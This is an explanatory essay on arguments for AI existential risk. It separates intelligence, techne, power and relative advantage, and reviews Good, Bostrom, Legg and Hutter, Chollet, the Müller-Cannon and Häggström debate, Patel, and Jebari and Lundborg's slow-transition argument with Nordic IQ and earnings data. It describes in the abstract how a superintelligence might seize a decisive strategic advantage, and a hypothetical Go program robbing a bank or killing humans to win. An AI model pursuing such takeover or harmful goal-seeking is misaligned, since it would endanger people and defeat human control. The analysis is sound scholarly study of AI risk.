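# Intelligence, techne and relative advantage in AI risk

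## The question and its main terms

A common argument about artificial intelligence (AI) risk is that a machine far more intelligent than any human could overpower humanity, much as humans have come to dominate other animals. In this argument, intelligence is nearly the same thing as the ability to get things done in the world. Among humans the two have differed a good deal, as a comparison of two physicists shows.

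### Two physicists

Suppose two physicists have about equally good brains, but one was born in 1500 and the other works today. The first has Euclid's geometry, Ptolemy's astronomy, a quadrant and a few correspondents, and he dies before the telescope is invented. The second has calculus, quantum mechanics, a computer, lasers and colleagues on several continents. She discovered or invented almost none of what she uses. If they had changed places at birth, each would probably have done roughly what the other did.

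The two are alike in intelligence, the general problem-solving ability of a brain or an AI model taken by itself. They differ enormously in techne, the ability to solve practical problems with everything at one's disposal, including tools, inherited knowledge and organisation. The word is Greek for craft or skill. Jebari and Lundborg (2018) introduced it to the debate on AI risk in *The intelligence explosion revisited*, where they observed that human intelligence has changed little over historical time while human techne has improved considerably.

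Much of a modern physicist's techne lies outside her head. If she woke up in 1540, she would still know that a transistor is possible and roughly how one works, but she could not make one, because nobody could sell her purified silicon or the equipment to process it. She would also be without her instruments and the journals.

Power, by contrast, is the ability to change the world as one wishes from one's actual position, which includes authority, resources and access. A scholar in 1540 who had influence over an emperor could perhaps have started a war, while a junior researcher today could not, despite having vastly greater techne. The border between techne and power is blurred, because tools count towards techne and a person's position determines which tools she can use. A rough way to distinguish them is to ask whether she could solve the problem if others let her try, and then whether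 she is in a position to try.

Relative advantage is how far an agent's techne exceeds that of the people who could oppose it. If the modern physicist could take her whole laboratory back to 1540, her techne would far exceed that of every scholar alive. Among her present-day colleagues, it is unremarkable. Her ability is the same in both settings, but her relative advantage would be much greater in 1540.

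### From intelligence to domination

The argument that these terms are meant to clarify goes back to the British mathematician Irving John Good. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, Good (1959) wrote that once people had a good enough machine, they could use it to design a better one, and an "explosion" would then clearly occur. He expected machines to take over all the problems of science and technology. The result could be a utopia or the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled the matter, so he thought the important thing was to give them the aim of serving human beings.

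The best-known version came six years later, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965). Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. An "intelligence explosion" would follow, leaving human intelligence far behind. The first such machine would be the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Good nevertheless opens the paper by claiming that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early.

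An intelligence explosion is a rapid rise in machine intelligence caused by machines that improve machines. Good's reasoning shows at most that this process could start, not how far or how fast it would run. Yudkowsky, in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, identifies the key issue for its extent and speed as the returns on cognitive reinvestment, meaning how much further a machine improves when it uses its improved abilities to improve itself. Good's 1965 passage also doesn't conclude that such a machine would dominate. Its conclusion is about intellect, and its proviso about docility assumes that a machine of superior intellect might be hard to control.

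The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) supplied much of the vocabulary for the rest of the argument. Bostrom observes that other animals have stronger muscles or sharper claws but humans have cleverer brains, and he attributes human dominance to what those brains can do. The fate of gorillas now depends more on humans than on gorillas. If machine brains surpassed human brains in general intelligence, the fate of humanity would likewise depend on what the machines did. Bostrom defines a superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. It might obtain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for its holder to achieve complete world domination. It could then form a singleton, a world order with only one effective decision-making agency at the highest level.

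Bostrom accounts for tools and institutions by tracing them to human brains. In a short essay also titled *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2009) credits brains with the complex social organisation and the accumulated technical, economic and scientific advances that support modern civilisation, and suggests that human brain power is arguably the chief factor limiting how fast civilisation develops. If that is right, a large gain in intelligence should soon bring a large gain in techne. The example of the two physicists shows that the connection can be weak within one lifetime, but it doesn't settle how strong the connection would be for a machine that could think far better or faster than any human, or could copy itself.

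The argument also needs a premise about goals. According to Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, intelligence and final goals can vary independently, so that no one should assume that a very intelligent machine will want what humans want. Set out in steps, the whole argument is roughly this:

1. People will build a machine at least as intelligent as the ablest humans.
2. That machine will improve itself or design better successors, until machines are far more intelligent than humans.
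3. Machines far more intelligent than humans will be able to overpower humanity.
4. Nothing ensures that the goals of such machines will be compatible with human survival or welfare.
5. Building such a machine therefore poses an existential risk.

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of some other permanent and drastic loss of what humanity could have become.

Some versions of the argument don't state premise 3 separately. In *Intelligence Explosion*, Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) argue that there is a substantial chance of human-level AI before 2100, that there is then a good chance vastly superhuman AI would follow through an intelligence explosion, and that an uncontrolled explosion could destroy everything people value, although a controlled one would bring enormous benefits. The last claim includes the step from superhuman intelligence to the power to destroy.

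Premise 3 requires three things. The machine must turn its intelligence into techne, which may call for experiments, equipment, materials and cooperation. Its techne must exceed that of whoever resists it, and it must be in a position to use that techne. Someone can accept that a machine would be far more intelligent than any person and still doubt any of the three. Others may think all three would follow almost automatically from a big enough lead in intelligence.

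*Are we close to an intelligence explosion?* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025), an article for the Future of Life Institute, shows how easily an argument about intelligence can shift to other advantages. Hastings-Woodhouse considers the objection that raw intelligence is not enough for a large effect on the world, since personality, circumstance and luck matter too, and the most intelligent people have not always been the most powerful. She replies that differences in intelligence among humans could be microscopic beside the gap between humans and a superintelligence. She then adds that AI systems can work around the clock, share new knowledge instantly with their copies, and run in thousands or millions of copies at once. These are good reasons to expect such systems to have great practical ability, but the objection was about raw intelligence, and a million cooperating copies also have the advantages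 of an organisation.

### Four claims about risk

"Sufficiently intelligent" can thus refer to intelligence or to techne, and "sufficiently" can mean that the ability reaches a fixed level or that it far exceeds what others have. Together, these readings give four different claims. Relative advantage is strictly a gap in techne, so the intelligence row of the table uses a lead in intelligence instead.

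| | Absolute level | Relative advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Intelligence** | A machine becomes dangerous once its own problem-solving ability passes some fixed level, whatever humans or other machines can do. | A machine becomes dangerous once it is far more intelligent than those who might oppose it. |
| **Techne** | Danger begins once someone, human or machine, can do a particular destructive thing, even if everyone else can do it too. | Danger begins once one party's practical ability, tools and organisation included, far exceeds that of everyone who could stop it. |

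Claims about a point of no return in machine intelligence usually refer to an absolute level of intelligence. Hastings-Woodhouse writes of a "critical threshold", which AI systems reach when they become better than top human engineers at improving their own capabilities. The engineers are a benchmark for a level of ability. The Watershed's commentary *Relative Superintelligence* describes a starker version, "actual" superintelligence, which is superhuman without reference to any particular person, field or software set-up.

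Bostrom uses gorillas to illustrate a lead in intelligence. They were as clever as before, but their position became precarious because another species had become more intelligent than them. On this view, a machine might be dangerous to people who had no other help, but much less dangerous if they had equally intelligent machines on their side.

Dangers from an absolute level of techne can arise without a superintelligence or a would-be conqueror. Nielsen (2024) argues that a deeper understanding of the world enables technologies that give people ever more power both to improve it and to damage it. The essay treats artificial superintelligence as one case of this recurring problem, alongside genetic engineering, nanotechnology and others. Some recent writing describes the intelligence explosion itself in terms of technological progress. The entry *Intelligence explosion* on the EA Forum,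 a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, defines it in terms of an AI that rapidly attains superhuman intellectual ability. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) instead describes AI that could drive a century of technological progress in just a few years, and includes new weapons of mass destruction among the resulting problems. Such a weapon could kill a great many people even if its owner's enemies also had it.

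The remaining claim, about a relative advantage in techne, is closest to the idea of a decisive strategic advantage. The EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* points out that a technology that would have let its owner dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today, and that dominating the world may be much harder than destroying it. *The bullseye framework*, an essay sceptical of AI doom, applies a similar test when it asks whether an AI could defeat all of humanity combined. On the human side, it counts the world's resources, a willingness to take drastic measures under serious threat, and access to the AI throughout its development. An AI that tried and failed would give humanity what the essay calls a warning shot. How demanding the test is depends on the baseline, meaning whoever the AI is compared with.

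The same event can support one of these claims and count against another. For example, an AI model might enable any competent laboratory to design a dangerous virus. If its developer releases the model to everyone, the absolute level of techne rises across the world, but no laboratory gains much advantage over another. If the developer keeps the model to itself, far fewer people can make the virus, but the developer gains an advantage over everyone else.

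### What to measure and what to prevent

Each claim needs different evidence. To find out whether a model has reached a dangerous level of intelligence, investigators would test it by itself on hard problems and compare its score with a fixed threshold. To find out whether it has a lead in intelligence, they would also need to know how the ablest people, or other models, do on the same problems. For an absolute level of techne, they would look at practical results, such as whether someone with the model, a budget and ordinary laboratory supplies can produce the harmful thing. For a relative advantage in techne, they would have to give the AI and its opponents the tools each would really have and see who prevails. A model could do brilliantly on an examination and poorly in a laboratory, or do well in both and still face better-equipped defenders.

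The remedies differ as well. If the danger comes from a fixed level of intelligence, the obvious precaution is to stop training models before they reach it, whereas if it comes from an AI's lead over its overseers, they can try to keep up, for example by using other models. The Watershed commentary argues that so long as a system is superhuman only relative to certain people or fields, a more capable system can audit its work, and the auditor need only be better in the field in question. "Actual" superintelligence would rule out that solution.

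If a risk depends on reaching a fixed level of techne, harm can be prevented by keeping the ability or its ingredients out of reach, through safeguards on models, controls on dangerous materials and checks on who orders them, or by protecting the likely victims. Slowing the leader down, denying it resources or strengthening everyone else can help when the risk depends on a relative advantage in techne.

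The last of these can conflict with the precautions against a fixed level. Giving many parties a powerful system makes it harder for any of them to dominate the rest, but it also increases the number who could use the system to do something terrible. Restricting it to a few parties has the opposite effects. A related problem arises with Good's (1962) hope that the world would eventually have just one "futuristic oracle", controlled by the United Nations. He wanted only one because several machines might come into conflict with one another. But if the United Nations ever lost control of it, there would be no comparable machine to counter it.

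## What "intelligence" means in arguments for AI risk

The argument that a very intelligent machine could overpower humanity uses the word "intelligence" at almost every step, but the people who make it don't all mean the same thing by it. Some mean success at reaching nearly any kind of goal, while others mean a mental ability such as abstract reasoning or quick learning. Getting from intelligence to power takes much less argument under the first definition, because being able to reach nearly any goal is already close to having power.

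### Achieving goals in many environments

The best-known wide definition comes from *Universal Intelligence* (2007), by the AI researchers Legg and Hutter. They wanted a measure that would suit people, animals and machines, so they looked for what psychologists' definitions had in common. In their summary, intelligence "measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Reasoning, planning and learning are means of achieving goals, and a machine could get the same effect from capacities that no human has.

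To make the idea exact, they picture an agent and an environment taking turns. The environment sends an observation and a reward, which is a number between 0 and 1, and the agent responds with an action. The agent always tries to collect as much reward as possible. Since the rules of the environment settle what earns a reward, the same set-up can represent a game of chess, a maze or a job. The formula is

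$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_{\mu}^{\pi}$$

where

- $\pi$ is the agent, a rule that picks the next action from everything that has happened so far;
- $\mu$ is one environment, and $E$ is the set of all environments that a computer could in principle simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1;
- $V_{\mu}^{\pi}$ is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment;
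- $K(\mu)$ is the complexity of the environment, meaning the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on some chosen reference computer;
- $2^{-K(\mu)}$ is the weight of the environment, which halves with every extra bit;
- $\Upsilon(\pi)$, the weighted sum, is the agent's "universal intelligence".

The weights reflect Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest explanation of the evidence. Most people who see the series 2, 4, 6, 8 expect 10 next, although a complicated polynomial fits the same four numbers and gives 58. An agent that expects simple patterns tends to do well on this measure.

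A toy example with two environments, both adapted from Legg and Hutter's paper, shows how the sum works. In the first, the agent has two buttons and earns a reward whenever it presses a different button from last time. In the second, the agent starts at the bottom of a playground slide. Each round it can rest there for a small reward, or climb for no reward and then slide down in the next round for sixteen times the resting reward. In both environments, rewards halve in value from one round to the next. Scores are scaled so that the best possible total in each environment is 1, which means an agent that rests forever scores 3/16 in the second. Suppose the shortest programs for the two environments are 3 and 5 bits long. Real programs would be far longer, but these lengths keep the arithmetic easy.

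| Agent | Buttons (weight 1/8) | Slide (weight 1/32) | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remembers its last move, never looks ahead | 1 | 3/16 | 0.131 |
| Always climbs the slide, always presses the same button | 0 | 1 | 0.031 |
| Remembers and looks ahead | 1 | 1 | 0.156 |

The forgetful climber scores lowest because it fails in the simpler environment, which has more weight. If the slide had the 3-bit program and the buttons the 5-bit one, the climber would score 0.125 and the short-sighted agent 0.055.

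Program lengths depend on the reference computer, which is a difficulty for the measure. Legg and Hutter reply that changing the computer adds at most a constant to any program's length, and that the constant is small for reasonable computers. But according to *What the F\*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?* (2025), a survey of the field, a suitable choice of computer can make any software agent score as optimal. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects the appeal to Occam's razor altogether. The sum also can't be computed, because there is no general method for finding the shortest program. *Watts-Per-Intelligence* (2025) therefore uses a finite list of tasks with chosen weights, as the toy case does, so whoever draws up the list has to judge which tasks matter.

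The formula measures expected success over many environments, so an intelligent agent can still fail in the one it is in. Looser versions of the definition leave this unclear. Legg and Hutter imagine a man who lays twenty ten-dollar notes on a table, points to each in turn and asks "Yes or no?" The player gets the note each time he says "yes". By the thirteenth round an intelligent player has noticed the pattern and says "yes" again, and the man shoots him. A less intelligent player who had not noticed the pattern might have said "no" and lived. Saying "yes" was still the intelligent choice, given what the player knew.

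$\Upsilon$ is also an absolute measure. It does not depend on how well other agents do, unlike an IQ score, which places a person relative to other people.

### General mental ability and quick learning

Psychologists usually mean something narrower by "intelligence". People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and Charles Spearman named the common factor *g*, for general intelligence. Legg and Hutter quote a statement signed by 52 experts that describes intelligence as a "very general mental capability" that involves reasoning, planning, solving problems, thinking abstractly and learning quickly. This description doesn't include achieving one's goals, though all of these abilities help with that.

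Raymond Cattell divided general ability into fluid intelligence, a flexible capacity to deal with new problems, and crystallised intelligence, a person's acquired knowledge and skills. The physicists of 1500 and today have fluid intelligence in common. Crystallised intelligence includes some inherited knowledge, which belongs to techne.

Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, goes further and excludes acquired skill from the definition. ARC Prize, the organisation that runs Chollet's tests, notes that developers can "buy" almost any level of skill for a system if they can give it unlimited training data or built-in knowledge. Chollet therefore defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skill over a range of tasks, given its initial knowledge, its experience and how far the tasks depart from that experience. Suppose two students pass the same Hungarian exam, one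 after ten years in Budapest and the other after three months with a textbook. They have equal skill, but the second learned far more efficiently.

The most recent test in Chollet's series, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), measures efficiency by counting the actions a system takes to solve a small game-like environment it has never seen, and compares the count with human performance. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that tests built on Chollet's definition may measure aptitude for one class of abstract puzzle rather than intelligence in general.

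Another problem with using Chollet's definition in arguments about risk is that a system might be dangerous without being particularly intelligent in his sense. A system that learns slowly could still be very good at breaking into computers if its developers had trained it on an enormous amount of material, and the computers' owners would have just as much to fear from it. Efficient learning matters more when a machine must deal with situations that nobody prepared it for, as a machine trying to overpower humanity presumably would.

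### A charge of equivocation

These differences do no harm if an argument keeps to one meaning throughout. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, contend that the standard argument for existential risk switches between two. They reduce it to a pair of premises:

1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and it would be out of human control.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.

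The conclusion is that superintelligent AI poses an existential risk. Müller and Cannon think that both premises are true, but in different senses of "intelligence". In the first, they say, it means general intelligence of the human kind, but much more of it. In the second, it means instrumental intelligence, which is skill at finding the means to a given end. Bostrom's statement of the orthogonality thesis roughly equates intelligence with the capacity for instrumental reasoning. If the word changes meaning between the premises, the conclusion does not follow.

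They then try each meaning in both places, starting with general intelligence. Humans can ask whether their goals are worth having, and sometimes change them as a result. Someone brought up to count grains of sand could come to see that this was a poor use of a life. An intellect that greatly exceeds ours in virtually every domain ought to be able to do the same, so it is doubtful that it could have just any goal. *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024) similarly describes a conception of intelligence that includes working out which goals are worth pursuing.

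Now suppose that "intelligence" means instrumental intelligence throughout the argument. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go better than any human, has plenty of instrumental intelligence but threatens nobody, because it takes nothing beyond the board into account. To become dangerous, it would have to take into account that electricity, money and the opponent's state of mind also affect its chances of winning. Müller and Cannon call this moving to a wider frame. They compare a foot soldier, who looks for good ways to carry out an order, with a general, who may realise that losing this battle would help to win the war. A machine that can widen its frame in this way seems to have general intelligence after all, and they see no reason why it would not also assess whether its goals are good.

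Müller and Cannon illustrate the point with an imaginary "AlphaGo+++". In the usual story, this machine can come to think that it should rob a bank to bribe its opponent, or kill all humans to improve its chances, but not that some things are more important than winning at Go. Müller and Cannon find this limit arbitrary. They do not conclude that AI is safe, since badly designed or used instrumental AI could still cause very significant damage.

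### Häggström's reply

The mathematician Olle Häggström replied the same year in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021). He grants that a superintelligent machine could reflect on its goals but denies that it would normally change them.

If a machine whose only final goal is to make paperclips considered switching to the protection of ecosystems, it would judge the switch by its current goal, the number of paperclips. By that standard, switching is nearly always a mistake. Häggström allows for odd exceptions. For example, the machine would change its goal for the sake of paperclips if a stronger machine threatened to destroy every paperclip unless it switched, and promised to preserve a mountain of them if it did.

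He deals with AlphaGo+++ by distinguishing two senses in which a thought can be accessible to a machine. The machine may be able to consider whether a proposition is true, or it may be able to conclude that it is true. A superintelligence could consider anything that humans can, but it would not conclude that the moon is made of green cheese, because that is false and intelligence helps one avoid false beliefs. If the machine uses "better" to mean "leads to more victories at Go", it will likewise reject the claim that keeping a promise is better, other things being equal, than breaking it.

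In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, Dung draws a related distinction between the ability to reason about morality and the motivation to act on the result. A superintelligence might write excellent papers on ethics and still want only paperclips. When Cannon posted the paper he co-wrote for discussion on the forum LessWrong, as *Is the argument that AI is an xrisk valid*, several readers also objected that an agent can consider a proposition without being moved by it.

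Häggström's reply to the charge of equivocation succeeds. Both premises can refer to general intelligence, including the ability to reflect on goals, so long as reflection doesn't by itself replace the goals. Müller and Cannon would have to show that it does. That humans sometimes revise their goals is weak evidence for this, because humans have many desires and may only be weighing some of them against others. A machine with a single final goal would have no other final goal to weigh against it.

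Häggström also claims that all intelligence can be viewed as instrumental. This claim is less secure, and he doesn't need it to answer the charge. He stipulates that his paperclip machine has a stable final goal, and he admits that his defence is somewhat circular on this point. Three contested positions in moral philosophy would together undermine his defence: that there are objective moral truths, that any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, and that whoever knows them must act on them. Häggström doubts that all three are true but does not rule it out. Dung thinks that even a strong link between moral judgement and motivation would not make a superintelligence safe. It would only imply that a machine that calls killing wrong, but kills everyone to make paperclips, was not making a sincere moral judgement.

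Whether real machines will have anything like a fixed final goal is a separate question. Dung points out that developers can use reinforcement learning to train a system to pursue almost any reward they specify, including a pointless one, and that the system may become superhumanly good at it. He leaves open whether this also holds for the broad practical abilities of a superintelligence, which might be hard to train without restricting the system's goals. Häggström has shown that the argument can use one meaning of "intelligence" consistently, but it remains uncertain whether its second premise is true of the machines people will actually build.

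The first premise has its own weakness, because it includes the claim that a superintelligence would be out of human control. One reader on LessWrong objected that most people who worry about the risk say only that it *could* be, and a reply on the paper's behalf conceded that the argument might not need the stronger claim. Neither version explains how the machine gets out of control. Häggström writes that enough instrumental intelligence is just what a machine needs to maximise paperclips, because such intelligence is by definition good at achieving goals. That follows from the definition, but a machine that reasons superbly would not necessarily have instrumental intelligence in that sense.

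### Stalin and the physicists

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel ran into this problem when someone asked him what intelligence was. He said it was the ability to achieve your goals across a wide range of domains. The other person asked whether that made Donald Trump the most intelligent person in the world, with Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin close behind. In his May essay *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, Patel (2026) accepts that he had in effect defined intelligence as power, which he writes would make Stalin the most intelligent person who ever lived.

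Patel then tries a narrower definition of intelligence as something like skill with abstract concepts and spatial puzzles. The most powerful people are not the best at this. Physicists, for example, do not run the world. He thinks this is because power comes mostly from having the authority and trust to make many people work with you. An American president is powerful because hundreds of millions of people regard his government as legitimate. AI systems are currently getting better at tasks such as coding, which Patel thinks is not very strongly connected with power.

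The example of Stalin is a stronger objection to the everyday version of the wide definition than to Legg and Hutter's formula. Stalin achieved goals in many domains. He could not design an atomic bomb, but he could order physicists to do it. That power came from his office, which was a feature of his environment. The formula measures average performance across a great many environments, and he would lack that power in most of them, so his success in the Soviet Union is little evidence of how he would score. But people who argue about AI risk seldom have the formula in mind, and if they count every kind of success as a sign of intelligence, Patel's objection applies to them.

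His point about physicists is weaker than it looks, because intelligence can contribute a great deal to power without being the only thing that does. Suppose, for illustration, that power depends equally on intelligence, charm, ambition and luck, which are independent of one another and each follow a bell curve. The most powerful person in a million would then, on average, be only about as intelligent as the top one per cent, and thousands of people would be more intelligent. Most views of how power works, other than the view that it depends only on intelligence, therefore imply that the most powerful person will probably not be the most intelligent.

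Differences among humans may also be a poor guide to differences between humans and machines. In a troop of gorillas, size and temper may matter more than cleverness in deciding who leads. Someone who studied only gorillas might conclude that cleverness counts for little, and so badly underestimate humans. Humans also had weapons and organisation, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of their intelligence, but it does show that a trait can matter little within one species and a great deal between two. Evidence about humans covers too narrow a range of intelligence to show whether a far larger lead would bring power.

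A reader of Patel's essay on the EA Forum further objected that the people who are brilliant at physics are usually not the ones who are brilliant at politics, so humans must find a way to combine these abilities. One AI system could have both, and thousands of near-identical copies of it could work towards the same goals. The point about combining abilities is about intelligence, since a machine that understands both people and physics would be more intelligent than one that understands only physics. The point about copies, like Hastings-Woodhouse's, is about numbers and organisation.

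Patel thinks groups matter more than individuals. He cites the economist Garett Jones, who found that a person's IQ is only modestly correlated with income, while a nation's average IQ is strongly correlated with how well the nation does. Richard Trevithick invented the high-pressure steam engine and died poor, but having many people like him helped Britain build an empire. The national correlation calls for some caution, because wealth and schooling can also raise test scores. Patel expects automated firms to outcompete everyone else by ordinary commercial means, and doesn't expect one AI to outthink the world. If he is right, machines could still become very powerful, but much of their power would come from what they own and how they work together.

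### A person in a robot suit

*On the universal definition of intelligence* (Chen, 2026) compares six definitions of intelligence to find one that suits humans and AI systems equally well. One of Chen's criteria, borrowed from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, is that a scientific definition should stay close to the way people already use the word. Chen gives the example of defining intelligence as the time someone takes to run 100 metres, which would fail by this criterion. A definition on which wearing a powerful robot suit made someone more intelligent would also do badly. The suit would let her lift cars, break down doors, walk through fires and achieve many other goals she couldn't before, but nobody would say it had made her more intelligent.

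The suit doesn't make its wearer more intelligent by the psychologists' definition, because strong arms don't help with a test of abstract reasoning. It doesn't by Chollet's definition either, because the wearer learns at the same rate as before and would need just as many moves to solve an unfamiliar puzzle.

Under Legg and Hutter's definition, the result depends on where the agent ends and the environment begins. If the agent is the woman and the suit together, she collects more reward in every environment where strength is useful, so her measured intelligence rises. If the agent is only her brain, the suit is part of the environment and the brain's score doesn't change. Legg and Hutter present the formula as very general about an agent's sensors and limbs, so it works with either boundary and doesn't specify which to choose.

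Chen's own proposal combines the ability to predict the future with the ability to benefit from the predictions. A strong person and a weak one may both foresee that a wall is about to fall, but only the strong one can hold it up. If benefiting means choosing well among the actions one already has, the suit adds no intelligence, but if it includes having better actions to choose from, the suit adds a good deal. Elsewhere Chen treats differences in perception and movement as separate from differences in intelligence, which favours the first reading.

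The boundary is harder to draw for AI systems, because much of their equipment helps them think. A faster chip lets a model do more reasoning before a deadline, and *Watts-Per-Intelligence* accordingly treats measured intelligence as a property of an algorithm and its hardware together. A search engine supplies knowledge, and a second copy of the model can check the first one's work. Someone who counts all this as part of the machine will find it more intelligent than someone who counts only the trained model, even though they may agree on everything it can do. One convention is to count the trained model and the hardware it needs to run as the machine, and its search engine, laboratory, money and fellow copies as equipment. This keeps the robot suit and its equivalents out of the measure of intelligence.

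### Power by definition or by evidence

Anyone who argues from superintelligence to the defeat of humanity therefore faces a dilemma. Suppose intelligence is the ability to achieve goals, including the ability that comes from tools, allies and position. Then it is nearly true by definition that a machine far more intelligent than humanity could overpower it, because overpowering people who resist is one such goal. It is only nearly true because a machine could be excellent at achieving goals on average and still fail at this one, like the intelligent player with the ten-dollar notes. But this definition makes it harder to show that people will build a superintelligent machine. Besides showing that a machine will surpass every mathematician and programmer, one must show that it will get hold of factories, money and cooperation, in competition with everyone else who wants them.

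If intelligence is instead an ability of the mind, such as general reasoning or efficient learning, then tests can provide evidence that machines are approaching or passing the human level, and the prediction of superintelligence no longer depends on assumptions about factories. That such a machine could overpower humanity is then a substantive claim about the world, which could be false. It might be true of a machine with a thousand laboratories but not of the same machine on a single disconnected computer.

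Someone who uses the narrow meaning to argue that superintelligence is coming, and the wide one to argue that it would be unstoppable, skips the step that most needs evidence. Häggström's defence against the charge of equivocation doesn't cover this case, because that charge was about whether intelligence includes reflection on goals. Sceptics can make the reverse mistake. The fact that brilliant people are often powerless shows that power doesn't follow by definition from the narrow kind of intelligence, but not that a large enough lead in it would fail to bring power in practice.

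## Techne and the argument for a slow transition

A machine could reason better than any human and still have little techne. Jebari and Lundborg argued from this possibility that if machines ever overtake humans in practical ability, they will probably do so gradually, and that human organisations could keep them under control.

### The steps of the argument

The abstract of their paper makes five claims:

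1. Human intelligence has changed little over historical time, while human techne has improved considerably.
2. Techne varies more from one person to another than intelligence does.
3. If machines were to surpass human techne, the transition would therefore probably be prolonged rather than explosive.
4. Constraints on the intelligence explosion imply that human organisations could control AI.
5. If that is right, people should work on ways of controlling AI instead of assuming that control is impossible.

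The abstract doesn't explain how each claim leads to the next, so the argument has to be reconstructed. It plausibly starts from a picture in Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, taken from Yudkowsky. The gap between a village idiot and Einstein looks large to us, but it may be tiny on a scale that also includes mice and future machines. A machine that moved steadily up this scale would spend a long time below the human range, then pass through it so quickly that people might still be dismissing it as stupid a month before it outclassed them all.

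Jebari and Lundborg can accept this picture of intelligence but reject it for techne. A farmer with hand tools and the head of an engineering firm may be about equally intelligent, but they differ enormously in what they can get done. A machine would have a long way to go from the farmer's techne to the firm head's, so people would have time to notice its progress.

Claim 1 supports this by showing that techne can grow a great deal while brains stay much the same. It also suggests a constraint on the explosion. An AI company designs new models using data centres, engineers and decades of published research. A machine as intelligent as one of the engineers would have much less techne than the company, so it could not immediately take over improving machines.

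On this reconstruction, claim 4 follows because if an organisation has more techne than a machine, it can test the machine, monitor it, withhold equipment from it and switch it off. A long transition would give organisations time to get better at all of this before machines caught up with them.

Claim 1 is roughly right, although intelligence test scores have risen. *On the Shape of the Ability-Earnings Relation* (Terviö 2023), a preliminary study of Finnish conscripts, reports that men born in 1962 averaged 5.05 on the military's nine-point scale. The average had reached 5.87 by the mid-1990s, when the military apparently recalibrated the scale. One point is half a standard deviation, so the rise was about 0.4 standard deviations, or six IQ points. Part of it may reflect better schooling, because two of the three subtests also measure skills taught at school. Even the full six points is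 tiny compared with the improvement in astronomical instruments from the quadrant to the radio telescope.

### Chief executives and top earners

Claim 2 is harder to test because techne and intelligence have no common unit, and IQ only measures intelligence relative to other people. Psychologists set the average IQ at 100 and the standard deviation at 15. Those numbers would be the same whether everyone were nearly equal in intelligence or some people were a thousand times as intelligent as others.

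An easier question is whether people with a great deal at their disposal are also exceptionally intelligent. If they are not, a person's techne must depend heavily on factors other than intelligence. Sweden has unusually good data on this because its military used to test the intelligence of nearly every man at 18.

*Are CEOs born leaders?* (Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer, 2018) linked these tests to later careers. The sample contains 1.3 million men born between 1951 and 1978, about 26,000 of whom ran a company at some point between 2004 and 2010. The cognitive test covered inductive reasoning, verbal comprehension, spatial ability and technical comprehension. Psychologists also interviewed the conscripts and scored their non-cognitive ability, which reflected qualities such as persistence, emotional stability and willingness to take responsibility. The military also recorded their height.

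The table shows where the median chief executive of a large company stood. Large companies are those with assets of more than 10 billion kronor, or about 1.3 billion dollars.

| Measure | Share of the population below him |
|---|---|
| Cognitive ability | 83% |
| Non-cognitive ability | 92% |
| Height | 74% |
| The three traits combined | 95% |
| Labour income | 99.9% |

The combined score weights each trait by how well it predicts becoming a chief executive, which gives 58 per cent of the weight to non-cognitive ability and 31 per cent to cognitive ability. More than 60,000 men in the sample had a better combined score than the median large-company chief executive. Some of them had become doctors or academics and may never have wanted the job. But even the higher-scoring men in lower-level managerial careers outnumbered large-company chief executives by more than 100 to one.

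Large-company chief executives earned about twelve times as much as the general population, and the three traits accounted for only about a tenth of this premium. The traits also explained about 7 per cent of the variation in the size of the companies that chief executives ran. By Adams and colleagues' definitions, a large company had at least 100 times the assets of a small one, yet the average cognitive ability of their chief executives differed by only about two-thirds of a standard deviation, or about ten IQ points.

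This evidence comes from men in a single country who were tested before they had much training or experience. The nine-point scale also puts roughly the top 4 per cent into a single class, so it provides little information about people of exceptional intelligence. And the size of a company reflects its chief executive's power at least as much as his techne. If the board dismisses him, he loses that power immediately but keeps his techne.

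Pay is an even less direct measure of techne, but it allows a comparison across the whole working population. Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol (2023), in *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners*, studied 59,000 Swedish men who had taken the conscription test. Better-paid men had higher scores on average, but scores levelled off at about one standard deviation above the mean, and the top 1 per cent of earners scored slightly lower than the men just below them in pay. The top 1 per cent earned twice as much as those in the top 2 to 3 per cent (Linköping University, 2023). Cognitive ability was also unrelated to the differences in prestige between accountants, doctors, lawyers, professors, judges and members of parliament.

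The cause of the difference at the top is less clear. An announcement by the University of Amsterdam (2023) suggests that luck probably plays a major role, along with the social environment a person was born into. But the study measured only cognitive skills, so non-cognitive abilities, such as those that predicted who became a chief executive, could also explain part of the difference.

The plateau may not hold elsewhere. Terviö made the same comparison with Finnish data and found no plateau. Average ability rose more and more steeply towards the top of the earnings scale. Among the top 1 per cent of Finnish earners, 29 per cent had scores in the highest of the nine classes, whereas in Sweden the share of such men fell sharply above the 97th percentile of earnings. Terviö could not explain the difference. He wondered whether the two countries separate wages from capital income in different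 ways, or whether some future top earners in Sweden had not tried very hard on the test. His result is more striking because Statistics Finland had replaced the very highest wages with a single typical value, which would tend to hide a steep rise at the top.

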